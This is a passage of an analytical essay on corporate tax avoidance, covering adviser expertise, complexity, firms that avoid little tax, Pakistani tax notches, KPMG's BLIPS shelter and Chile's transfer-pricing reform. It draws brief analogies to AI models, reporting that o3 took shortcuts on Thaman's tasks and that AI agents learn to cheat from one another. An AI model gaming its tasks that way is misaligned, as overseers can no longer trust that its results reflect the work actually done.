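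Better preparers also seem to help less where expertise is already plentiful. Zwick found no detectable effect of preparer characteristics among the largest tenth of companies. This is only suggestive, because the effect was also statistically insignificant in some groups of smaller companies. But Barrios and Gallemore's estimates were also smallest for the largest companies. If more expertise has diminishing returns, avoidance might rise with skill at first and then level off, at least for strategies the best advisers already know.

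### One hundred provisions

Zwick's results raise the question of how complexity affects the value of expertise. A complex tax code can contain more gaps than a simple one, but it also makes each one harder to find.

Many loopholes arise when rules that are harmless separately interact. A code with 100 provisions contains 4,950 pairs of provisions (100 × 99 / 2) and 161,700 groups of three (100 × 99 × 98 / 6). Suppose one pair in 1,000 and one group of three in 10,000 creates a usable gap, and each combination takes an hour to check.

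| | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| Gaps, on average | About 5 | About 16 |
| Time for one person to check them all, at 2,000 hours a year | 2.5 years | 81 years |
| Hours of work per gap found | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The triples contain three times as many gaps as the pairs, but each gap takes ten times as long to find. An amateur who searches for a week will almost certainly find nothing. An expert who can rule out 95% of the triples at a glance, without discarding any real gaps, needs about 500 hours to find each one. In this example, complexity slows the search for everyone but makes expertise much more valuable.

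Wang and Huang counted combinations of an AI system's tools in a similar way. It is easy to read too much into either count, because most combinations never matter. *Income Taxes and Compliance Costs* points out that a change in the rules on income earned abroad has little or no effect on someone who never earns any. If the 100 provisions fell into ten groups of ten, and provisions interacted only within their own group, there would be only 450 pairs to check.

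Interactions between tax rules can also reduce the value of a tax benefit. Until 2017, the United States had a corporate alternative minimum tax, a second calculation meant to stop profitable companies from using deductions and credits to escape most of their tax. Among the largest companies, those that paid it were about 20 percentage points less likely to claim the refund for past losses. Zwick considers this suggestive evidence that the interaction with the minimum tax made the refund less valuable.

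### Rules against avoidance add complexity

That minimum tax was itself a rule against avoidance, and it apparently made companies less likely to use a benefit that Congress intended. Such rules can also create new gaps. In the example, adding one provision to the existing 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples, which contain about 0.6 new gaps on average at the assumed rates. The new rule still reduces the total number of gaps if it reliably closes at least one old gap, but if it closes one only half the time, it slightly increases the total on average.

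Counting gaps is a crude way to judge a rule, because a rule that closes a gap used by thousands of companies may be worth having even if it opens several that nobody finds. But rules against avoidance also increase demand for experts, who can then sell their clients other services. In Chile, for example, the tax advisory industry grew after the government tightened its transfer-pricing rules.

Zwick quotes a 2006 report in which the US Treasury warned that a complicated tax code creates "opportunities for those who are willing to exploit the system" and makes it harder for the IRS to detect violations. The Treasury also said that the growing number of targeted provisions was diverting IRS staff from basic enforcement. Complexity could therefore help experts both find more gaps and face less scrutiny. But the Treasury was arguing for simplification and did not measure either effect.

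### Does complexity favor experts?

The Tax Complexity Index uses surveys of tax advisers to score countries on the complexity of their tax systems. Researchers can use these scores to test whether companies avoid more tax in countries with complex rules, but even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Those countries may also have more multinationals or higher tax rates, or they may have written complex rules in response to aggressive avoidance. A country-level score also cannot show whether complexity helps experts more than other taxpayers.

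A better test would compare experts' advantage under simple and complex rules. The refund Zwick studied has complex rules, since a company must recalculate its past tax returns to claim it, and expert preparers did have an advantage there. But the study does not report how much the same preparers helped with a simple deduction, so the 13.5-point difference could reflect better preparers doing everything more carefully.

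Taxpayers can also respond to complexity by buying help, which should narrow the gap between them. *Income Taxes and Compliance Costs* calls complexity a primary reason for the growing use of assisted preparation, and adds that technology probably reduces the burden by identifying which provisions apply to each taxpayer. If every adviser were equally good, a more complex code would raise the fees taxpayers pay without giving some of them an advantage.

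Advisers vary in quality, however. In 2011, 96% of American corporations used an outside preparer, so a lack of paid help does not explain the low rate of refund claims. In Zwick's data, 26% of preparers with at least three eligible cases never claimed the refund. Zwick also describes two investigations in which the US Government Accountability Office sent people to have individual tax returns prepared and found serious errors and inconsistent advice, sometimes within the same firm. Clients who don't understand the rules also have trouble recognizing a good preparer, so paying for help narrows the gap less than it might.

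Complexity can discourage even the largest companies, which have plenty of expertise, from claiming tax refunds. Zwick concludes that complexity lowers the use of refunds among large companies because a claim can interact with other provisions and with audits. Among refunds worth more than waiting, the share left unclaimed fell from 65% for the smallest companies to about 25% near the 90th percentile of size, then rose to 43% for the largest. Some of the largest companies may have understood the rules and decided that the money was not worth the trouble.

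Complexity thus probably widens the gap between well-advised and badly advised small companies in their use of intended tax benefits. It plausibly does the same for loopholes, since finding them also takes knowledge and time, but the evidence for that is much thinner. A convincing test would track the clients of strong and weak advisers as a legislature made one ambiguous provision more complicated and left a similar one unchanged.

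## Capable firms that avoid little tax

Hiring an expert seems to lower a company's tax bill, yet many companies that can afford excellent advice appear to pass up tax savings. Tax researchers call this the *undersheltering puzzle*. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, helped identify it in 2002. Chicago Booth's *Businesses, Want to Pay Less Tax?* quotes his remark that it is unclear, "given the wide variety of shelters, why any business pays tax at all".

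A hypothetical example shows why it is puzzling that capable firms avoid little tax. A shelter costs $1 million in fees and saves $10 million in tax. If the IRS finds it and wins in court, the company repays the $10 million plus a 20% penalty. The company comes out ahead on average if the chance of this is below 75%. If the IRS finds only one such shelter in three, even a scheme that would certainly fail in court gains the company $5 million on average.

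Researchers have not resolved why some capable firms avoid little tax. *The Asymmetric Tax Consequences of Foreign Tax Haven Use* notes that some companies pay the full statutory rate or more, even though the documented risks of avoidance remain fairly low.

### Tax rates over ten years

A company's tax rate in any one year depends heavily on timing, so *Long-Run Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew, 2007) compares the cash taxes companies paid over periods of up to ten years with their pretax profits over the same periods. The average rate among 2,077 American companies was about 30%, but about a quarter kept their rates below 20%.

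Some of the companies paying 30% may have been unable to get their rate down to 20%. A clothing company, for example, may have few patents to move to a tax haven. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The curious case of declining tax rates*, ten-year rates were highest in printing and publishing (37.2%) and apparel (35.5%), while makers of business equipment were more likely to keep theirs low. But industry explained little of the variation in rates.

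Other observable characteristics don't explain much either. In an online appendix to *Explaining Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Belnap, Kroeger and Thornock report that their 31 variables, including size, research spending and the use of havens, together explain about 5% of the variation in annual cash tax rates. McCombs School of Business' *What Makes Companies Dodge Taxes?* attributes 34% of the differences between companies to investment opportunities, but that is 34% of the explained 5%, or less than 2% of all the variation. The unexplained part could include large differences in willingness to avoid tax, but it also includes luck and measurement error.

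Some companies may also appear to avoid little tax because they avoid it in ways that don't lower their tax rate. Suppose a company with $100 million of profit pays tax at 35%, then postpones $20 million of that profit in both its tax return and its published accounts. Its tax falls from $35 million to $28 million, but its reported profit falls to $80 million, so its rate is still 35%. *Conforming Tax Avoidance and Capital Market Pressure* (2015) developed a separate measure for this kind of avoidance because the usual ones miss it.

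### A similar decline at home and abroad

Unlike purely domestic companies, multinationals can shift profit between countries. If growing skill at international tax planning had driven American companies' tax rates down, multinationals' rates should have fallen faster. *Changes in Corporate Effective Tax Rates Over the Past 25 Years* (Dyreng, Hanlon and colleagues, 2017) found that rates fell about equally fast in both groups. The average cash tax rate fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year from 1988 to 2012, although the statutory rate rose from 34% to 35%. Multinationals' rates fell on their US profits as well as their foreign ones.

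| | 1988 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinationals | 34% | 28% |
| Domestic companies | 32% | 24% |

These figures come from an early version of the study, summarized in the Tax Foundation's *New research shows multinational corporations have no tax advantage over domestics*. Markle and Shackelford also found similar tax rates for multinationals and domestic companies in *Do Multinationals or Domestic Firms Face Higher Effective Tax Rates?*, which covers a wider sample of 10,642 companies from 85 countries.

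Domestic companies may also have become better at tax planning, but they would have had to improve about as fast as multinationals while using a narrower set of methods. A shared cause, such as more generous deductions, would be a simpler explanation. Dyreng and colleagues looked for such a cause in changes to tax law, accounting rules and companies' characteristics, but could not explain most of the decline.

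A later study, *Are Declining Effective Tax Rates Indicative of Tax Avoidance?* (Drake, Hamilton and Lusch, 2020), attributes the domestic half of the puzzle to the way companies account for past losses. A company that loses $100 gains a possible future deduction, worth $35 at a 35% tax rate. If it doubts that it will earn enough to use the deduction, it records a *valuation allowance* that cancels the $35 in its accounts. If it then earns $100, it removes the allowance, and its reported tax for that year falls from $35 to zero. As in the earlier example of a company whose profit only made up for a loss, the 0% rate looks like avoidance when the loss year is left out.

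Drake and colleagues found that this bias explains almost all of the decline in domestic companies' rates over 20 years. If they are right, the domestic decline provides little evidence about tax planning, and profit shifting could still explain the multinational decline. The correction is most convincing for rates based on the tax expense in companies' accounts. Drake and colleagues show that cash tax rates, which the 2017 study mainly used, have the same bias, but it is less clear how much of the decline that study found is explained by it.

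*The Declining Cash Effective Tax Rates of US Domestic Firms* offers another explanation for the fall in cash rates. It links the decline between 1994–1998 and 2011–2015 to a fall in larger domestic companies' tax rates relative to those of smaller ones. Large companies may have become more skilled at avoiding tax, or they may have benefited more from new deductions.

### Executives who change companies

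If the same company pays more tax under one chief executive than under another, its resources are probably not the whole explanation. Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew (2010), in *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, tracked 908 top executives who worked at more than one company between 1992 and 2006. Their method amounts to fitting this equation:

tax rate = company effect + executive effect + year effect + other company characteristics + error

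An executive gets a negative executive effect if all their companies pay unusually little tax while they work there. Reported tax rates differed by about 11% between the quarter of executives with the highest effects and the quarter with the lowest. Education, age and tenure did not explain which executives had low rates. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers suggest that executives may matter by setting the "tone at the top", without necessarily working on tax themselves. An executive who tells the tax department to be bolder makes the company more willing to avoid tax without making it more skilled at doing so.

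Later work casts some doubt on the method. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) reexamined a 2003 study by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar that used it to measure managers' influence on matters such as debt and research spending. When Jarosiewicz and Ross altered the data by randomly assigning managers to companies where they had never worked, the managers appeared to matter about as much as in the real data. This can happen because the equation estimates a separate effect for each manager, so a few years of chance variation can look like a personal style.

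Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, replies that this test can miss real effects when few managers change companies, and recommends testing each dataset separately. Dyreng and colleagues ran a similar check on their tax data, but this is only modestly reassuring because Bertrand and Schoar had run one too. Carow also shows that the method understates how strongly managers' effects depend on their personal traits. The failure to find a role for education is therefore weak evidence that skill does not matter.

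Studies that measure managers' ability directly have conflicting results. *The Role of Managerial Ability in Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Koester, Shevlin and Wangerin, 2017) found that companies with more able managers had cash tax rates about 3% lower. In Belnap and colleagues' regressions, companies with more able managers had higher cash tax rates. Koester and colleagues measured how efficiently executives manage a company's resources in general, which is a poor guide to their knowledge of tax law.

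### Savings that companies turned down

The best direct evidence of unused savings comes from a 2007 survey of corporate tax executives, reported in *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance* (Graham, Hanlon and colleagues, 2014). Of the 509 companies that answered, 395 said they had considered a tax strategy proposed by an outside firm and decided against it. These companies knew about the strategy, unlike many of the small companies that missed the refunds Zwick studied.

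| Reason for rejecting the strategy | Companies rating it important |
|---|---|
| It lacked business purpose or economic substance | 86.1% |
| It could harm the company's reputation | 69.5% |
| The IRS might detect and challenge it | 62.1% |
| It could attract bad press | 57.6% |

Legal risk accounts for the first and third reasons, because a plan without a business purpose can fail a purpose test. A company that rejects such a plan may have lawyers good enough to see that it would fail. The earlier calculation also assumed that the IRS would miss most shelters, but a company that is audited often cannot count on that. Legal risk therefore partly explains why some capable firms avoid little tax, without assuming restraint.

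Reputation is harder to assess as an explanation. Larger companies, more profitable ones and retailers worried about it most, and companies that worried more had higher long-run cash tax rates. Concern about reputation could therefore help explain why some of the best-resourced companies avoid little tax. But executives may overstate that concern, and the survey covered only 26.5% of the companies invited.

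Studies of companies caught using tax shelters have found little damage to their reputations. Graham and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock of 113 companies whose use of shelters became public. These companies did not lose sales or replace their top executives or auditors unusually often, and they did not reduce their tax avoidance afterwards. Michelle Hanlon and Joel Slemrod had earlier studied 109 news events about shelters and found that share prices fell slightly, and more for retailers.

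The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because the companies with the most to lose from bad publicity may avoid shelters. A sample of companies that were caught would then consist mostly of those with little to lose. Gallemore and colleagues' result is good evidence that publicity did little harm to the companies in their sample, but it doesn't measure how many others avoided shelters for fear of publicity.

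When Belnap and colleagues added measures of reputation to their comparison, reputation ranked last of eight groups of variables in explaining cash tax rates and fifth in explaining reported ones. The measures were crude, such as a place on a list of admired companies, and using them cut the sample by almost 80%. Reputation may also affect the tax companies report more than the tax they pay. In a working paper that Graham and colleagues cite, companies that depended heavily on consumers reported higher tax rates than others but paid no more tax in cash.

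Firms have reasons to avoid tax shelters besides legal risk and bad publicity. The University of Iowa describes a study in which companies with good investment opportunities used fewer shelters, because they could earn more by investing the money elsewhere. Companies with unstable finances also used fewer, since a deduction is worth much less in a year without profit. Both groups may have had the skill to use shelters but little reason to.

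Managers can also have little incentive to pursue a real tax saving. In Graham and colleagues' survey, top management at 84% of public companies cared at least as much about the tax rate in the accounts as about the cash paid, compared with 48% at private companies. Postponing a $10 million tax bill for five years is worth about $2.9 million at an interest rate of 7%. But the accounts usually record the postponed tax as an expense now, so reported profit barely changes, and an executive whose bonus depends on earnings per share gains little from arranging the delay.

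Chief executives may also have a personal reason to avoid extreme tax rates. A study by James Chyz and Fabio Gaertner, summarized by the American Accounting Association (2017), found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs when their companies paid unusually high tax rates. After a 2002 law tightened corporate regulation, unusually low rates also predicted departures. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that companies caught using tax shelters did not replace their executives more often, because that finding concerns publicly exposed shelters rather than low tax rates.

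### Ability and willingness

The fixed-cost model can show how reluctance hides skill. In that model, a company facing a tax-rate gap *d* moves a share *d*/*c* of its profit, where a lower *c* can reflect greater skill. Reluctance adds a second cost, *r*, for the damage that managers fear to the company's reputation or their own careers. The company then moves *d*/(*c* + *r*). With *d* at 0.15, and profits large enough to cover the fixed cost:

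| | Share moved when reluctant (*r* = 0.4) | Share moved when not (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled company (*c* = 0.2) | 25% | 75% |
| Less skilled company (*c* = 0.3) | 21% | 50% |

The difference in skill changes the share moved by 25 percentage points among willing companies but only 4 among reluctant ones. A skilled but reluctant company moves half as much as a less skilled but willing one.

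The claim that exploitation grows with skill is about optimizers equally willing to exploit gaps, so a capable company that avoids little tax does not refute it. Such companies do show that capability alone is a poor predictor of exploitation. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 matched o3 on Thaman's tasks without taking any of the shortcuts o3 took.

Tax rates alone cannot separate a company's ability to avoid tax from its willingness to do so. The most useful data would be companies' internal records of every strategy their staff and advisers proposed, with the expected saving, the estimated chance of surviving a challenge and the final decision. The number of workable strategies a company found would indicate its ability, and the share it accepted at a given saving and risk would indicate its willingness. Graham and colleagues' survey records why companies rejected strategies, but not the savings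 they gave up or the strategies they accepted.

Such records should probably cover the decisions of top accountants and executives inside companies. Belnap, Hoopes and Wilde (2024), in *Who really matters in corporate tax?*, used confidential IRS data and found that these insiders explained more of the variation in tax outcomes than outside preparers and accounting firms did. The finding doesn't establish whether the insiders differed in what they knew or in what they were willing to do.

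Without internal records, researchers could look for events that change a company's willingness to avoid tax but not its skill at doing so. In 2012, after protests at its British stores, Starbucks said it would voluntarily pay another $16 million in UK tax. Its tax department presumably knew as much after the protests as before. One case is not enough to test the model, but a study could compare many companies under similar pressure, using their tax staff's earlier experience to measure skill. If the model is right, public pressure should reduce avoidance most at the companies with the most skilled staff.

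## Sudden changes in avoidance: thresholds in rules and mass-marketed shelters

Tax avoidance sometimes changes abruptly, and the simplest cause is what economists call a *notch*, a cutoff in the rules at which a person's total tax bill jumps. At a *kink*, only the tax rate on additional income changes, so the bill rises faster past the cutoff but does not jump.

Pakistan's income tax had many notches in the late 2000s because the rate for each bracket applied to a person's whole income, not just the part above the cutoff. For self-employed people, the rate rose from 10% to 12.5% when income passed 500,000 rupees (then roughly $6,000 to $8,000).

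| Taxable income (rupees) | Rate | Tax | Take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10% | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| 500,001 | 12.5% | 62,500 | 437,501 |
| 514,286 | 12.5% | 64,286 | 450,000 |

Earning one rupee more than 500,000 adds 12,500 rupees in tax. Anyone earning between 500,001 and 514,285 rupees would take home more by earning exactly 500,000. Taxpayers who understood the rule and could adjust their income would never report an amount in that range.

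### Bunching below the cutoff

Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, developed a way to measure how people respond to such cliffs, or notches. Without a notch, the number of taxpayers at each income should change smoothly as income rises. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers well away from each cutoff and extended it across the affected range. They then estimated how many people had moved from the extra taxpayers just below the cutoff, called *bunching*, and the missing taxpayers just above it. Because the cutoffs are round numbers, which many people report anyway, they also separately analyzed taxpayers whose reported incomes were not multiples of 1,000.

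The version of the study in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* covers about 4 million tax returns. If the curve predicts 100 self-employed people in each 500-rupee band, the results imply that an extra 170 to 550 people were just below the cutoff, depending on the notch. But between 51% and 86% of the self-employed people the curve predicted just above the cutoff were still there, as were about 90% of wage earners. If everyone responded, bunching would be 1/(1 − *a*) times as large, where *a* is the share of people who don't respond. For the self-employed, that is two to seven times as large.

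A 2008 change in the law helps confirm the cause. It offered wage earners an alternative schedule that replaced the notches with kinks. In an earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared at the old cutoffs, except for a little at 500,000 rupees, below which wage earners still didn't have to file a return. They found no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks, even though the tax rate on additional income there was as high as 60%.

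Some of the bunching may come from people working less rather than from avoidance. Among wage earners, about two thirds of the bunching also appeared in the wages that employers reported, which are hard for an employee to falsify. Self-employed people have more freedom to change what they report, but the method cannot distinguish working less from avoidance or evasion.

Another notch in the same tax system affected people with both wages and self-employment income. They paid the lower rates for wage earners on all their income if less than half of it came from self-employment. Many reported a share just under half, which they could have achieved by relabeling some of their income. Others reported exactly 50% and so faced the higher rates. They may not have known how their income divided, or they may have aimed for 50% without realizing that the share had to be below it.

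### Experience and mistakes

Kleven and Waseem's 2012 draft also compares taxpayers who probably differed in sophistication. It uses a regression to predict who reported an income within 500 rupees above a cutoff, where a slightly lower income would have left them better off. Among self-employed people and unincorporated firms, 1.02% did so in 2007. People who had been registered taxpayers the year before were 0.64 percentage points less likely to do so than newcomers, and firms were 0.26 points less likely than individuals. Those who had made this mistake the year before were 13 points more likely to make it again.

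Limited understanding seems to explain some of these mistakes. In the thesis version, 15 to 30% of the self-employed people in the ranges just above cutoffs had also entered a tax bill that did not match their reported income, compared with 5 to 10% of those just below.

This is decent evidence that more knowledgeable taxpayers respond more to the same rule. The comparison is imperfect because the cutoffs are closer together at low incomes, so poorer taxpayers are more likely to land just above one by chance. The regression adjusts for income only in broad groups.

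The evidence does not show that exploitation jumps at some level of skill. Mistakes became less common slowly between 2006 and 2009, as one would expect from gradual learning. The tax bill jumped at a certain income, for novices and experts alike. Similarly, the exploit rate of the AI models Thaman tested rose sharply at the fifth step because of how the task was built.

### Companies near a threshold

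Companies also respond to cutoffs that change how closely they are monitored rather than their tax rate. In Spain, a special tax office monitors companies that report more than €6 million of revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that companies cluster just below this threshold to avoid the stricter monitoring. The response was stronger in industries whose transactions leave a longer paper trail, where extra monitoring is presumably more effective. Companies that want to hide income have the most reason to stay below the threshold.

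*Production vs Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2013) studies a kink in Pakistan's corporate tax. Most companies owed 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was higher. The two amounts were equal when profit was 1.43% of turnover. Below that point, a company gained nothing by exaggerating its costs, because its tax depended only on turnover.

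Many companies reported profits very close to 1.43% of turnover in 2006, 2007 and 2009. The bunching vanished in 2008, when the government had abolished the turnover tax. In 2010 a 1% turnover tax moved the crossover point to 2.86%, and companies bunched there instead. Companies cannot have lost their skill for a single year, so the rule must have caused the bunching. Best and colleagues attribute it mainly to evasion through overstated costs, so it is better evidence about sudden responses to rules than about avoidance in particular.

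### How a strategy became a product

The wave of American tax shelters in the late 1990s was a different kind of sudden change. *The New Market in Corporate Tax Shelters* (Bankman, 1999) was an early account. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on the accounting firm KPMG, describes a shift from answering individual clients' questions to designing generic "tax products" and looking for buyers.

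Selling a shelter to many clients spreads the cost of designing it. Suppose a strategy costs $4 million to design and $200,000 to carry out for each client. A single client would have to pay $4.2 million, but 100 clients could pay $240,000 each. If the strategy shelters gains that would otherwise be taxed at 20%, the gain a client needs to break even falls from $21 million to $1.2 million, even though no client has become more skilled.

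KPMG set up a Tax Innovation Center to generate new products and had more than 500 by 2003. Senate staff studied four of them in detail. For each of the four, KPMG wrote a model opinion letter advising that the strategy would probably survive an IRS challenge, and reused the letter for its clients. For three of the four, the law firm Sidley Austin Brown & Wood supplied a second, nearly identical letter to each client, often without speaking to the client. KPMG also searched confidential data from clients' tax returns for likely buyers and used a telemarketing center in Indiana to make cold calls.

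| Product | Sales period | Buyers | Buyers per year | KPMG's fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 1996–1999 | 80 | 20 | $17 million |
| OPIS | 1998–1999 | 111 | 56 | $28 million |
| BLIPS | October 1999–October 2000 | 186 | 186 | $53 million |
| SC2 | March 2000–September 2001 | 58 | 39 | $26 million |

The buyer counts and fees are KPMG's own figures, and Senate staff saw evidence that the true fees were higher. KPMG designed OPIS to replace FLIP, and BLIPS to replace OPIS. All three produced large paper losses that buyers could deduct from real income, so the ninefold rise in buyers per year probably came more from better selling than from a better strategy.

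BLIPS worked roughly as follows, with invented amounts:

1. A bank lent $50 million to a client's shell company at an unusually high interest rate. In return for the high rate, it paid the company a further $20 million as a "loan premium".
2. The company put the $70 million into an investment partnership, which took over the debt.
3. For tax purposes, the client counted only $50 million as debt and therefore claimed to have invested $20 million.
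4. The partnership paid back the bank, and the client claimed a loss of about $20 million that had never occurred.

The bank took little risk, because the borrower had to keep 101% of the loan proceeds on deposit there. For the 169 buyers with recorded figures, BLIPS cut federal tax by $1.4 billion, or about $8.3 million each. KPMG's average fee was about $285,000. Buyers also paid banks, lawyers and investment advisers, but the saving was so large that cost alone is unlikely to have kept wealthy people from using such a scheme earlier, and they also had to know that it existed.

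Most companies that knew about a shelter did not buy it. KPMG's telemarketers contacted thousands of companies about SC2, which reduced tax on a company's income through a temporary gift of shares to a charity, but only 58 bought it. Some of the others may have had little to gain, but the low response also fits the earlier evidence that many companies knowingly turn down tax savings.

KPMG denied promoting tax shelters. In its 2003 statement to the subcommittee, it said the strategies belonged to "an earlier time at KPMG," with different regulations and market conditions. Critics of the firm wrote the Senate report, but much of their evidence comes from KPMG's own emails and sales figures.

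### Son of BOSS

BLIPS belonged to a family of shelters nicknamed Son of BOSS, after the Bond and Option Sales Strategy that PricewaterhouseCoopers had sold. According to the IRS, advisers marketed these shelters aggressively in the late 1990s and 2000, mainly to wealthy individuals. In August 2000 the IRS declared them abusive, and in 2004 it offered a settlement that required buyers to give up all the claimed losses and, in most cases, pay a penalty.

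More than 1,200 taxpayers qualified for the settlement and paid over $3.7 billion, according to the IRS's *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative*. According to TaxProf Blog, about 750 others did not accept or did not qualify, so the IRS knew of roughly 2,000 participants. The IRS estimated in *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* (2004) that they had understated their tax by more than $6 billion.

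These totals show that the shelter reached many people within a few years, but not exactly how fast it spread. Nearly four years after declaring the shelter abusive, the IRS (2004) announced that it had learned of at least 500 undisclosed transactions in 90 days. It found many of them through investor lists obtained from promoters. A graph of known cases by date of discovery would therefore show a jump in 2004 caused by the IRS's investigations rather than by taxpayers' behavior.

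Large companies bought shelters too. According to Accounting Today's *GAO Report Tax Shelters Draining Revenues*, 207 of the Fortune 500 obtained shelters from their auditor or another accounting firm between 1998 and 2003. The total revenue lost to shelters is less certain. Testimony to the House Ways and Means Committee (1999) criticized Bankman's estimate of $10 billion as unsupported and pointed out that corporate tax payments had risen by more than 80% since 1992. But payments might have risen even more without shelters. A senator later cited official estimates that losses averaged $11 billion to $15 billion a year from 1993 to 1999, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*, but these averages don't show when the losses grew.

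### How shelters spread between companies

Promoters copied one another. KPMG began selling mass-marketed products partly because rival firms were doing well with them. PricewaterhouseCoopers also sold FLIP, and Wachovia Bank first referred its clients to KPMG for FLIP and later sold it to them directly. Which shelters a buyer heard about could therefore depend on their bank or accountant.

Shelters might also spread when companies imitate one another, or when a director of a company that uses one sits on another company's board. *The Spread of Aggressive Corporate Tax Reporting* (Brown, 2011) studied the spread of one shelter, corporate-owned life insurance, using theories of how innovations spread and why organizations come to resemble each other. In this shelter, a company insured its employees' lives, borrowed against the policies and deducted the interest, while the value of the policies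 grew untaxed.

The abstract of Brown's 2008 dissertation on the same shelter reports some evidence that companies with more aggressive financial accounts were more likely to adopt it. Companies more visible to investors were less likely to adopt it. Both results fit differences in willingness better than differences in skill, since a company that already stretches accounting rules may be more willing to stretch tax rules, and a visible company may have more to lose from bad publicity.

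Even a strong link between board ties and shelter adoption would be hard to interpret, because companies that share directors often resemble each other and may share an accounting firm that sold both of them the shelter. To show that directors spread the idea, researchers would need to find that companies adopted the shelter after gaining a tie to an earlier user, and that similar companies with the same advisers but no such tie did not.

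### Greater skill or a shared strategy?

Designing these shelters took skill. Mark Everson, the IRS commissioner in 2003, described their creators as "often extremely sophisticated" and said that new financial products had given them more tools. Greater capability may therefore have made the first version of a shelter possible.

The later surge in buyers is better explained by the sharing of shelters than by growth in the buyers' own skill. The Senate staff doubted that many BLIPS clients understood the transactions, even though KPMG's opinion letters stated that each client had independently reviewed their economics. Many Son of BOSS investors also had trouble with ordinary tax duties. Financial Advisor's *Tax Problems Plague Son of Boss Participants* reports that the IRS charged investors almost $30 million in penalties for failing to file or pay on time. Some may have been short of cash,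 but people who had suddenly become expert at tax would be unlikely to incur so many of these penalties.

Other changes may have added to the surge. The stock market boom of the late 1990s gave more people large gains to shelter, without changing anyone's skill. Weak enforcement also made selling shelters more attractive. In 1998 a KPMG tax professional calculated that the firm would earn an average of $360,000 from each OPIS sale and risk a penalty of at most $31,000 for not registering the shelter with the IRS. New disclosure rules followed in 2000.

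The answer also depends on who counts as the optimizer. Hiring KPMG could count as a sudden gain in capability, because a client and KPMG together were far more capable than the client alone. But the clients themselves only gained access to an existing strategy, which they could use without being able to find another. A few skilled designers changed the behavior of about 2,000 taxpayers, so the average skill of taxpayers would have been a poor guide to the amount of avoidance. Average skill is a poor guide for the same reason wherever exploits are easy to copy, including among AI agents that learn to cheat from one another.

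## What happens when individual gaps are closed

When legislators or tax officials learn of a strategy such as Son of BOSS, they often respond with a *targeted patch*, a rule aimed at one known way of avoiding tax. Companies may then avoid less tax, or they may avoid about as much using another method.

The fixed-cost model of profit shifting helps explain when each outcome is likely. Suppose a company can move profit to a haven through inflated invoices or through interest on loans from its haven subsidiary. If the two routes had separate costs, closing one would not affect the other, because the company would already be using the other up to the point where moving another dollar cost as much as it saved. The company would switch routes only if the costs were linked. One plausible link is that auditors look harder at a company when it reports less profit in total.

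The company in the next table earns $30 million and faces a tax-rate gap of 15 points. Each route costs 0.15*s*² per dollar of profit, where *s* is the share of profit that route moves. Auditors' attention adds another 0.075*t*² per dollar of profit, where *t* is the total share moved by both routes.

| | Both routes open | Loan route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Share moved by invoices | 25% | 33% |
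| Share moved by loans | 25% | 0% |
| Total share moved | 50% | 33% |
| Tax saved, minus these costs | $1.125 million | $750,000 |

Closing the loan route removes 25 points of profit shifting, but the company shifts about 8 points through invoices instead. The fix works better if the haven subsidiary costs $1 million a year to run. The remaining $750,000 doesn't cover that, so the company closes the subsidiary and shifts no profit.

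### Chile's 2011 reform

Chile's transfer-pricing reform of 2011 was an ambitious patch. It adopted the standards of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax policy, and made three main changes:

- Companies had to report all their transactions with foreign affiliates and explain how they had set the prices.
- Companies now had to justify their prices, whereas before the tax authority had to show that they were wrong.
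- The tax authority doubled its number of transfer-pricing experts and tripled what it spent on their pay. It carried out 7 transfer-pricing audits in 2010 and an average of 54 a year from 2012 to 2015.

The new law took effect in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2013. On an index of how strictly 30 countries policed transfer prices, Chile ranked second to last in 2010 and fourth in 2012.

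Before the reform, multinationals in Chile paid their affiliates in a country more when its tax rate fell, while their payments to unrelated firms there did not respond. Bustos and colleagues tested whether the reform weakened this difference. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

log(payment + 1) = β₁ (tax rate) + β₂ (tax rate × affiliate) + β₃ (tax rate × affiliate × after reform) + other factors

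β₂ measures how much more sensitive payments to affiliates were before the reform, and β₃ measures how that changed. If the reform worked, β₃ should be positive and cancel part of the negative β₂. The estimates were −0.049 for β₂ and −0.013 for β₃, so the sensitivity rose slightly, if it changed at all. The 95% confidence interval for β₃ runs from −0.034 to 0.007. Even at the favorable end of that range, the reform would have reduced the sensitivity by only a seventh, which makes this much more informative than a typical insignificant result.

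The sensitivity did not fall for royalties, services or interest. Trade in goods was harder to study because customs records don't show whether the buyer and seller belong to the same group. Bustos and colleagues inferred this by matching the records to companies' tax filings, and again found no fall in sensitivity.

Bustos and colleagues also compared the tax paid by multinationals with the tax paid by Chilean companies that traded abroad but had no foreign affiliates. The estimated effect of the reform ranged from −0.18% to +0.58%, depending on how many later years they included, and was never close to statistically significant. By one estimate, Chile was losing the equivalent of 20% of multinationals' corporate tax to profit shifting, so a gain of 0.58% would have recovered about 3% of the loss. This comparison is weaker than the one between payments because the multinationals were on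 average more than six times as large as the other companies. The researchers adjusted for size and industry, and checked that the two groups' domestic sales had moved in parallel.

### How compliance work led to tax planning

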